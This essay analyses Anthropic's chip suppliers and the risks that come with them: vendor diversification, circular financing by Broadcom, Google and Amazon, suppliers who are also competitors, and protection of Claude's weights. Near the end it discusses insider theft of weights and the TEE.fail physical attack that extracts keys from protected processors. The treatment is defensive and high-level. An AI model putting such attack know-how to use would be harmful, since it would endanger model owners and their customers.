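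Outages at cloud providers are also mostly independent. On 20 October 2025, a fault in Amazon's cloud in Northern Virginia disrupted thousands of companies for much of the day. Nine days later, a faulty configuration change took down parts of Microsoft's cloud around the world. Neither outage spread to the other company's cloud. Using several providers therefore offers some protection, but Anthropic could get the same protection by renting Nvidia's GPUs from all of them.

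Problems at one memory maker can affect the vendors unequally. In mid-2025, AMD was using Samsung's 36-gigabyte HBM3E stacks in its MI350 series while Samsung was still struggling to get Nvidia's approval for them. A buyer that could use AMD's chips was therefore less exposed to that problem than one that relied on Nvidia.

TSMC has had no long halt in recent years. In April 2024, Taiwan had its strongest earthquake in 25 years, and TSMC evacuated some of its factories. It had more than 70 per cent of its equipment running again within ten hours. Another earthquake, in January 2025, cost it about NT$5.3 billion (roughly $160 million), which is small for a company its size. These cases show that TSMC copes well with earthquakes of that strength, but they are poor evidence of how it would cope with a blockade or a war.

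If TSMC stopped production completely, Claude could keep running on the chips already in data centres, but Anthropic would lose new deliveries and, eventually, replacements for broken chips. This would seriously damage Anthropic, whose plans depend on several gigawatts of new chips in 2027, but it would have some time to respond, for example by making its models cheaper to run or raising prices.

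In June 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to all countries. Zhou reported that Anthropic suspended all customer access to them until the government lifted the restrictions. This was the most complete interruption on record, and having the same models ready on other vendors' chips didn't help because the restrictions applied to the models, not the chips.

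### Whether four vendors secure a larger share

TSMC could be a bottleneck for all the companies Anthropic buys from directly. Forkast argued that no single landlord, cloud provider or hardware vendor controls the bottleneck in Anthropic's system, which is largely right if only those direct suppliers are considered.

Buying from all four vendors may get Anthropic more chips in a shortage than buying from one would, even though the vendors share suppliers, because each has its own allocation of TSMC's output and its own memory contracts.

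Whether this works depends on how the vendors ration their chips. Suppose a shortage lets every vendor fill 80 per cent of its orders, and a buyer wants 100 units:

- If the vendors cut all orders by the same proportion, the buyer gets 80 units whether it orders everything from one vendor or 25 units from each of four.
- If no vendor will sell more than 30 units to any customer, a buyer with one vendor gets 30. A buyer with four still gets 80.
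- If one vendor can fill only half its orders and the other three can fill 90 per cent, a buyer with four again gets 80. A buyer with one gets either 50 or 90, depending on which it chose.

In the last case, the buyer with four vendors does better than 80 only if it can move orders from the vendor with a shortage to one with spare chips. It would need software that runs well on both kinds of chip, which Anthropic has, and uncommitted money, which is harder for Anthropic to keep available because of its minimum-spend contracts.

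SK hynix's long-term contracts show that large customers do reserve memory years ahead, which supports one part of the reply. But the vendors also sell to Anthropic's rivals. OpenAI buys from about as many chip designers as Anthropic does, so Anthropic's advantage is mainly over smaller or less flexible buyers. Amazon and Google could also keep scarce chips for their own services.

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic found a lot of extra capacity at short notice, much of it from SpaceX. That is encouraging, but Rijo reported that the $5 billion cost turned a second-quarter operating profit of $974 million into a third-quarter loss of $567 million. The SpaceX deal is also weak evidence about allocations at TSMC, because it included chips that SpaceX had already installed.

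Anthropic is also building direct ties with companies further up the supply chain. In May 2026, it named Micron, Samsung and SK hynix as infrastructure partners, according to Converge Digest's *Anthropic Raises $65B as its AI Infrastructure Buildout Accelerates* (2026). In November, TSMC's board approved investments of up to $500 million each in Anthropic and OpenAI. Neither announcement shows that Anthropic has reserved any memory or manufacturing capacity. An industry source told 전 that direct deals between AI companies and memory makers were still small but would probably grow. Anthropic's own chip could eventually give it a supply that doesn't depend on TSMC if Samsung, its reported partner, manufactures the chip.

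The best test of the reply would be to compare the share of orders that Anthropic receives on time with the share received by companies that rely on one vendor. Those companies would need to be about the same size as Anthropic and have ordered at about the same time, since a large customer that orders early may get better treatment anyway. The comparison should also include prices, because if Anthropic gets more chips only by paying more, the explanation may be its budget rather than its number of vendors.

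Deliveries in 2027 will provide some of this evidence, because Anthropic expects large amounts of new AMD, TPU and Nvidia capacity that year. If a memory shortage delays all three by several months, the extra allocations will have been worth little. The reply will look much stronger if one vendor is late and Anthropic covers the shortfall with another's chips at close to its long-term contract prices.

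## Suppliers that are also investors, lenders and competitors

Anthropic can run Claude on another company's chips, but that doesn't free it from a supplier whose money it needs. It also does little to reduce the risks from a supplier that competes with Anthropic, or one whose staff could copy Claude's parameters. Often one company poses all three problems. Google, for example, designs the TPU, owns 13.4 per cent of Anthropic, sells the rival Gemini models and runs data centres where copies of Claude are stored.

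### How Broadcom lends Anthropic the rent

Broadcom leases TPU racks to Anthropic and has agreed to lend it up to $42 billion to pay for them. The agreement took effect on 31 March 2026, and Rijo found its terms among the exhibits to the October filing:

1. An Anthropic subsidiary owes Broadcom a fee every quarter for leased equipment.
2. Anthropic can pay the fee with a note, which is a promise to repay later. Broadcom never hands over any cash, and Anthropic can't use the notes for anything except this rent.
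3. The note carries interest of 9 per cent a year. Each quarter, Broadcom adds the interest to the debt instead of collecting it.
4. If Anthropic issues a note during what the contract calls a "Breach Period", the rate is 13 per cent.

If Anthropic covered $1 billion of rent with a note and left it outstanding for five years, it would owe $1.56 billion at 9 per cent interest, or $1.90 billion at 13 per cent.

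Anthropic could use the notes to pay about a third of the $125.2 billion in rent it owes over five years, according to KSL's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*. The notes could convert into Anthropic shares, and Broadcom can bring in another company to provide the financing. Anthropic did not expect to issue any before its IPO.

Anthropic has little reason to borrow at 9 per cent while it has plenty of cash, so the notes are mainly a reserve for a bad year, though they may not be a dependable one. KSL reported a warning that certain defaults could make much of the lease debt due immediately and limit Anthropic's use of the notes. The 13 per cent rate implies that Anthropic could still issue some notes during a breach, but it might not be able to issue enough. In April 2026, Anthropic also had to deposit cash in a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit,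 and it may have to add more.

The notes also make it harder for Anthropic to switch vendors. If it ran short of cash, it could delay paying for Broadcom's TPUs but would need cash for AMD's GPUs, even if the GPUs were cheaper.

### What the suppliers have invested

Seven suppliers bought $26.0 billion of Anthropic's shares alongside the IPO, at the public price of $83 a share. Google and Nvidia bought $10 billion each, AMD bought $2.5 billion, Broadcom, Micron and Microsoft bought $1 billion each, and TSMC bought $500 million, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Amazon didn't take part, but it has the largest stake.

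The table adds earlier investments and money Anthropic can still draw. The last column compares each total with Anthropic's spending or rent commitment to the same company.

| Supplier | Invested so far | Still available | Total as a share of Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | About $18 billion | $15 billion | 30% |
| Google | About $33 billion | About $10 billion | 35% |
| Broadcom | $1 billion | $42 billion in notes | 34% |
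| Microsoft | $1 billion, plus any of the $5 billion it pledged in 2025 | Unclear | 2% to 13% |
| AMD | $2.5 billion | Up to $2.5 billion | No published price |
| Nvidia | $10 billion | Unclear | Sells through other companies |

Zinner reported that Google bought about $10 billion of non-voting preferred stock under an agreement signed in March 2026. The agreement also let Anthropic request up to $20 billion more by December 2030, depending on its revenue over the previous twelve months and on conditions in certain compute agreements with other companies. Google can defer the part tied to revenue if Anthropic misses its targets, though Anthropic says it has always exceeded them. Google's $10 billion purchase at the IPO reduced the amount Anthropic can still request to about $10 billion.

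Amazon's $18 billion consists of $8 billion in convertible notes (loans that can turn into shares) and $10 billion in preferred stock, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). Amazon's remaining $15 billion becomes available in $5 billion steps as Anthropic reaches compute capacity milestones in its contracts with Amazon.

AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares as part of the July supply agreement. Nvidia pledged to invest up to $10 billion in November 2025, and its purchase at the IPO probably fulfils that pledge. Microsoft pledged up to $5 billion at the same time, but it isn't clear how much of that it has paid or whether the $1 billion purchase counts towards the pledge.

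The contracts cap Google's ownership at 14.99 per cent and Amazon's at 12 per cent, although each company can waive its own cap. If a purchase would take Google over its cap, the excess becomes a loan called a rollover note (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%*, 2026). The rest of Amazon's notes also became rollover notes at the IPO, and will convert to shares only as room opens under Amazon's cap.

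Amazon owned 14.6 per cent of Anthropic after the IPO. Its 12 per cent cap probably uses a wider count of shares, because some of its notes converted at the IPO, so it must have been below the cap. Amazon's 1.94 billion shares are 10.7 per cent of the 18.1 billion that would exist if Anthropic issued all the shares its employee plans and other instruments allow. If all of Amazon's notes converted, its stake would rise to 23.6 per cent by the filing's count.

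Anthropic's big cloud suppliers have influence through their contracts, but their shares don't let them outvote its managers. They hold Class N stock, which normally has no vote, and a company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, according to Anthropic.

### Following a dollar around the circle

Circular financing means that a supplier gives a customer money, as a loan or in exchange for shares, and the customer uses it to buy the supplier's products. Here is what happens to one dollar from Google:

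1. Google pays Anthropic $1 and receives $1 of non-voting shares.
2. Anthropic pays the dollar to Google's cloud for time on TPUs.
3. Google reports $1 of revenue. Suppose it spends 60 cents on the chips, power and staff.
4. Anthropic uses the TPUs to train Claude or answer requests, and its customers pay for the results.

After the third step, Google has its dollar back and has effectively exchanged 60 cents' worth of computing for $1 of shares. This is a reasonable trade if customers later pay enough for Claude. If they don't, Google has reported revenue that it funded itself, and the shares it bought lose value too.

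Google buys Anthropic shares with cash, which Anthropic could spend on Amazon's Trainium chips instead of on Google's services. But Anthropic owes Google at least $121.3 billion by 2033, so much of Google's investment will probably return to Google. Broadcom's notes are more circular because the financing stays entirely among the companies involved.

Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) raised this concern in January 2025, before most of these deals existed. They described cloud partnerships that required AI developers to spend much of the investment they received on the investor's services.

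### Whether customers or suppliers pay the bills

Critics mainly worry that circular financing inflates demand. Broadcom expects about $115 billion of AI chip revenue in its 2027 financial year, and Anthropic should be its largest customer for these chips. Broadcom's own credit would fund part of those sales, so not all of them would be evidence of independent demand. Robert Leitao of Rothschild & Co told Reuters that the financing was a concentrated bet on two companies earning enough revenue to support it.

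Investment gains can also raise the suppliers' reported profits. Amazon recorded gains of $62.9 billion on its private holdings between January and September 2026, mostly from Anthropic (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*). These gains depend on estimates. Amazon valued its Anthropic convertible notes at $146.2 billion on 30 September, while Anthropic valued them at $130.5 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

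So far, though, Anthropic's customers have paid for most of its compute. Its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, compared with compute and infrastructure costs of $18.8 billion. About 44 per cent of the revenue came through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, where the buyers are mostly other businesses. The remaining $18.6 billion would nearly have covered the compute and infrastructure costs on its own. The cloud companies also buy Claude for their own products, which is a truer case of circular demand, but the marketplace figure doesn't measure those purchases.

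Anthropic also appears to have enough cash to pay this year's bills without depending on its suppliers. Mowshowitz found that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, and that it had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. Amazon and Google supplied about $41 billion before the IPO, or 29 per cent of the total raised if the figures cover the same fundraising.

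The reply is weaker for the years ahead. Anthropic's commitments from October 2026 to the end of 2030 come to $451.6 billion, excluding most of what SpaceXAI could charge. Anthropic had $131 billion and raised roughly $105 billion more from the IPO and the suppliers' purchases. If its revenue and its costs other than compute stayed at their third-quarter levels, it would have about $9.3 billion left for compute each quarter, or $158 billion by the end of 2030:

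131 + 105 + 158 = $394 billion

Anthropic would then be about $58 billion short. If other costs didn't rise, average revenue 20 per cent above the third-quarter level would close the gap. This estimate is crude, since other costs will probably rise and Anthropic will want more compute than it has already ordered. But its revenue rose by almost half in the third quarter alone, so it could plausibly close the gap.

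The suppliers' remaining offers come to about $70 billion, or 15 per cent of the same commitments. That money would be a cushion but couldn't replace customers. Customers can leave at any time, as Kahn pointed out, but most of the compute bills are fixed. The charge of circular financing is therefore mostly wrong about 2026. It could become right if growth stalls and Anthropic starts using Broadcom's notes to pay its compute bills.

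### Who loses if Anthropic stops paying

Epoch AI examined the $34.5 billion of debt that financed one set of TPU racks leased by Anthropic. A company created for the purpose borrows the money from investors, buys the racks and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments go towards the interest and principal, so a default by Anthropic could spread to those investors.

The lenders who provided $30 billion get their money back first and have a guarantee from Broadcom. Those who provided the remaining $4.5 billion have no guarantee and earn 8.5 per cent interest, compared with 5.75 per cent on most of the guaranteed debt.

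If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom could take over the lease or arrange for someone to sell the racks. The table shows who would lose money in a sale if the whole $34.5 billion were outstanding. This assumption simplifies the real schedule.

| Racks sell for | Lenders without a guarantee lose | Broadcom pays | Lenders with a guarantee lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| $32 billion | $2.5 billion | Nothing | Nothing |
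| $15 billion | $4.5 billion | $15 billion | Nothing |
| $0.5 billion | $4.5 billion | $29 billion | $0.5 billion |

Broadcom's maximum payment is reportedly $29 billion, so the guaranteed lenders lose money only if the racks sell for less than $1 billion. Broadcom has taken on most of the risk that used TPUs will be worth little. That risk is highest when Anthropic can't pay, because a slump in demand for AI would lower the price of AI chips everywhere.

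Broadcom is also backing a larger financing with a similar structure, $63 billion for racks due from 2027, according to its *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026). Broadcom supports the value of the chips up to the amount of the senior debt, and the investment firm Blackstone has committed to the junior debt. In a default, Broadcom could face payments on both sets of racks while losing a major customer and much of the value of its notes and shares.

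Google has similar exposure through data centre leases. Lenders provided about $15.2 billion for five data centres that the operator Fluidstack leases for Anthropic's use. Google covers part of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent. At one site, Lake Mariner, Google can then pay the missed rent and take over the lease. Google, which competes with Anthropic, could therefore end up running a data centre leased for Anthropic's use.

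Lucent and other makers of telephone equipment took a similar risk around 2000, when they lent heavily to new telecoms companies to help them buy more equipment. When many of those companies failed, the manufacturers lost both the loans and the sales. Anthropic has far more revenue than most of those borrowers did, but if demand for Claude fell, its use of four chip vendors would only spread the losses among them.

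### Buying from competitors

Forlini reported Anthropic's warning that its big cloud suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs" over Anthropic's and "gain insight" into its business. The final prospectus adds that the suppliers may favour other customers, including Anthropic's competitors "in which they have invested". The concern is realistic because Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI.

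A supplier could favour itself without breaking a contract by giving its own researchers the newest chips first, assigning its best engineers to help them, or declining to sell Anthropic more than the agreed amount. During a shortage, those choices could matter more than the price.

Suppliers also learn about Anthropic's plans and prices through routine business. Chip orders placed 12 to 18 months ahead show how fast Anthropic expects to grow, and requests for particular chip features could suggest how future models will be designed. Lichtenberg quoted the filing's statement that selling Claude through the cloud marketplaces gives their owners "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms". Google could use this information when it sells Gemini to the same customers. Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into these partnerships when she led the FTC, said the investments created the deep conflicts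 regulators had worried about.

Google's stake in Anthropic gives it only a weak reason to treat the company well. If Google took business worth $1 to Anthropic's shareholders and gained the same amount through Gemini, it would lose about 13 cents on its stake and come out 87 cents ahead. The cloud contract probably protects Anthropic better, because Google earns about $16.5 billion a year from it, but that protection is also limited if another customer would readily take the chips.

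SpaceX is the most awkward case. It owns xAI, which develops the Grok models, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) placed SpaceX behind Anthropic in the AI race. Starting in 2027, SpaceX could use its exit clause to take back the GPUs and train Grok on them.

SpaceX would give up a lot of revenue by cancelling the agreement. Anthropic's commitment is worth about 63 per cent of SpaceX's revenue on the yearly measure used by Cape Fear Advisors, and the full price is about $37 billion a year. But SpaceX might still cancel if xAI needed the chips for an important model, or if another customer offered more. Both are most likely during a shortage, when Anthropic would find the chips hardest to replace.

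Having several suppliers helps Anthropic if one of them refuses to serve it or demands too high a price. Anthropic could move its most valuable work to the others and drop some research until it found more chips. It would still have to make its minimum payments to the other clouds, and it couldn't move everything at once because their chips are already in use.

Using more suppliers doesn't stop them from learning about Anthropic's business, and may make the problem worse. Each additional host learns something about the company's plans, though none learns all of them. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX also share a motive to favour their own models, so their decisions aren't entirely independent.

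Some of Anthropic's suppliers compete with Claude, but AMD and Nvidia don't depend on selling a rival to it, and both want many successful AI developers to buy their chips. Anthropic gets much of the benefit of using these suppliers only if it also runs their chips in data centres that competitors don't control. If it uses Nvidia GPUs at SpaceX's site, a competitor can still shut them off, which isn't the case at Nscale, the data centre builder. Anthropic Direct could therefore reduce dependence on competitors more than a fifth family of chips would, although its first sites rely heavily on Google's TPUs.

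### Guarding the model's parameters

To run Claude, a chip must hold the model's weights (its parameters) in memory. Anyone who copies the weights has most of what Anthropic spent billions of dollars to create and can run the model without its safeguards. Encryption protects the weights on a disk or a network, but ordinary chips have to decrypt them to use them.

Using more hosts makes Anthropic less likely to lose all its capacity, since every host would have to fail, but it raises the risk of a leak because any one host could expose its secrets. If each host had an independent 1 per cent chance of a leak in a year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak would be 1 per cent with one host and 5.9 per cent with six. Anthropic could reduce this risk by keeping its most capable models at fewer sites, but its chips would then be less interchangeable.

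In May 2025, Anthropic began applying a stricter security standard, called ASL-3, to its most capable model at the time. Anthropic promised strong protection against most thieves, including criminal groups and corporate espionage teams. The standard did not cover governments that specifically target Anthropic, or insiders with lasting access to the systems that process the model's weights. Anthropic described more than 100 security controls, such as requiring two people to approve sensitive access and limiting how fast data can leave its systems.

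Limiting how fast data can leave works because models are large. If a model's weights take up a terabyte and data can leave at only 10 megabytes a second, a thief needs about 28 hours, which gives the security team time to notice. This only works if the thief has to use the monitored connection, and data centre staff may be able to reach the network equipment or the machines themselves.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, made this objection there in November 2025. He argued that Anthropic's security could be no better than that of the companies hosting its models. Anthropic had promised protection against corporate espionage teams, which he thought had to include teams at Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Those companies control the buildings and machines, and he doubted that Anthropic could stop a determined attempt by one of them. He concluded that Anthropic was probably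 violating its own policy.

Jason Clinton, a senior security official at Anthropic, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections without exception everywhere it deployed its models, including on cloud platforms. He did not discuss particular partners. His reply answers the charge that Anthropic held cloud platforms to a lower standard, but he did not say whether the protections would stop a cloud provider's own staff.

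Much of the dispute depends on who counts as an insider. The standard leaves out people with lasting access, such as a Google engineer who maintains the servers running Claude. On that reading, Anthropic kept its promise, but the promise was narrower than many readers would expect. But if Google's managers told the engineer to copy Claude, it would be hard not to call that corporate espionage, which the standard covers. Habryka's reading seems more natural when a company organises the theft, and Anthropic's position is stronger when an employee acts alone.

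Deliberate theft by a large cloud company is unlikely. The company could face criminal charges and lose the trust of every other cloud customer, and Amazon or Google would also endanger an investment worth well over $100 billion. Theft by an employee, for money or for a foreign government, is more plausible, and the company's good intentions wouldn't prevent it. SpaceX began hosting Claude six months after Habryka's post, so a fourth competitor now has physical control of machines that run it.

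Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. The new version, its third, separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the industry, and relies more on public goals and regular risk reports than on fixed promises. This makes it harder to accuse Anthropic of breaking a rule. The hosts' staff have the same physical access as before.

### Keeping the host out with hardware

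Confidential computing addresses the problem more directly. The processor encrypts its memory and prevents the machine's owner from reading it. It also records which software it has loaded and signs the record with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. Anthropic can check this record, a step called attestation, and send the key that decrypts Claude only if the software is the approved version.

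In June 2025, Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs published a design for confidential inference that protects both the model's weights and customers' requests. The simplest version uses an AI chip with this protection built in. For chips without it, a protected program on the server's ordinary processor decrypts the data and controls the AI chip, but the data is more exposed once it reaches that chip. Anthropic presented the design as research, so it isn't evidence that every copy of Claude runs this way.

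The four chip families offer different protection:

- Nvidia has offered confidential computing on its GPUs since the H100. It later extended the protection to the links between GPUs and, with Vera Rubin, to a whole rack.
- Google uses protected TPUs for some private Gemini requests, and lists the TPU 8tx as a variant for confidential inference.
- Amazon relies on Nitro, a set of chips and software designed to give its own staff no way to log in to a customer's server. It covers servers with Trainium, but this differs from a Trainium chip that encrypts its own memory.
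- AMD's central processors can encrypt a customer's memory. Protection on its GPUs is newer and has less of a record.

It also matters who built the chip's security. When Claude runs on a TPU in Google's data centre, Google designed the chip, controls the keys behind its attestation and owns the building, so Anthropic has to trust Google's assurance that Google can't get in. The same is true of Amazon and Trainium. When Claude runs on an Nvidia GPU at Microsoft or SpaceX, Nvidia vouches for the chip and another company runs the site, so a thief would probably have to defeat Nvidia's protection or get help from inside both companies.

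Someone with physical access to a server can still defeat some of these systems. In October 2025, academic researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, which uses inexpensive equipment attached to a server's memory to extract secret keys from protected Intel and AMD processors. They could then undermine attestation for Nvidia's GPUs as well. A data centre technician might be able to attach such a device, which an outside hacker would struggle to do.
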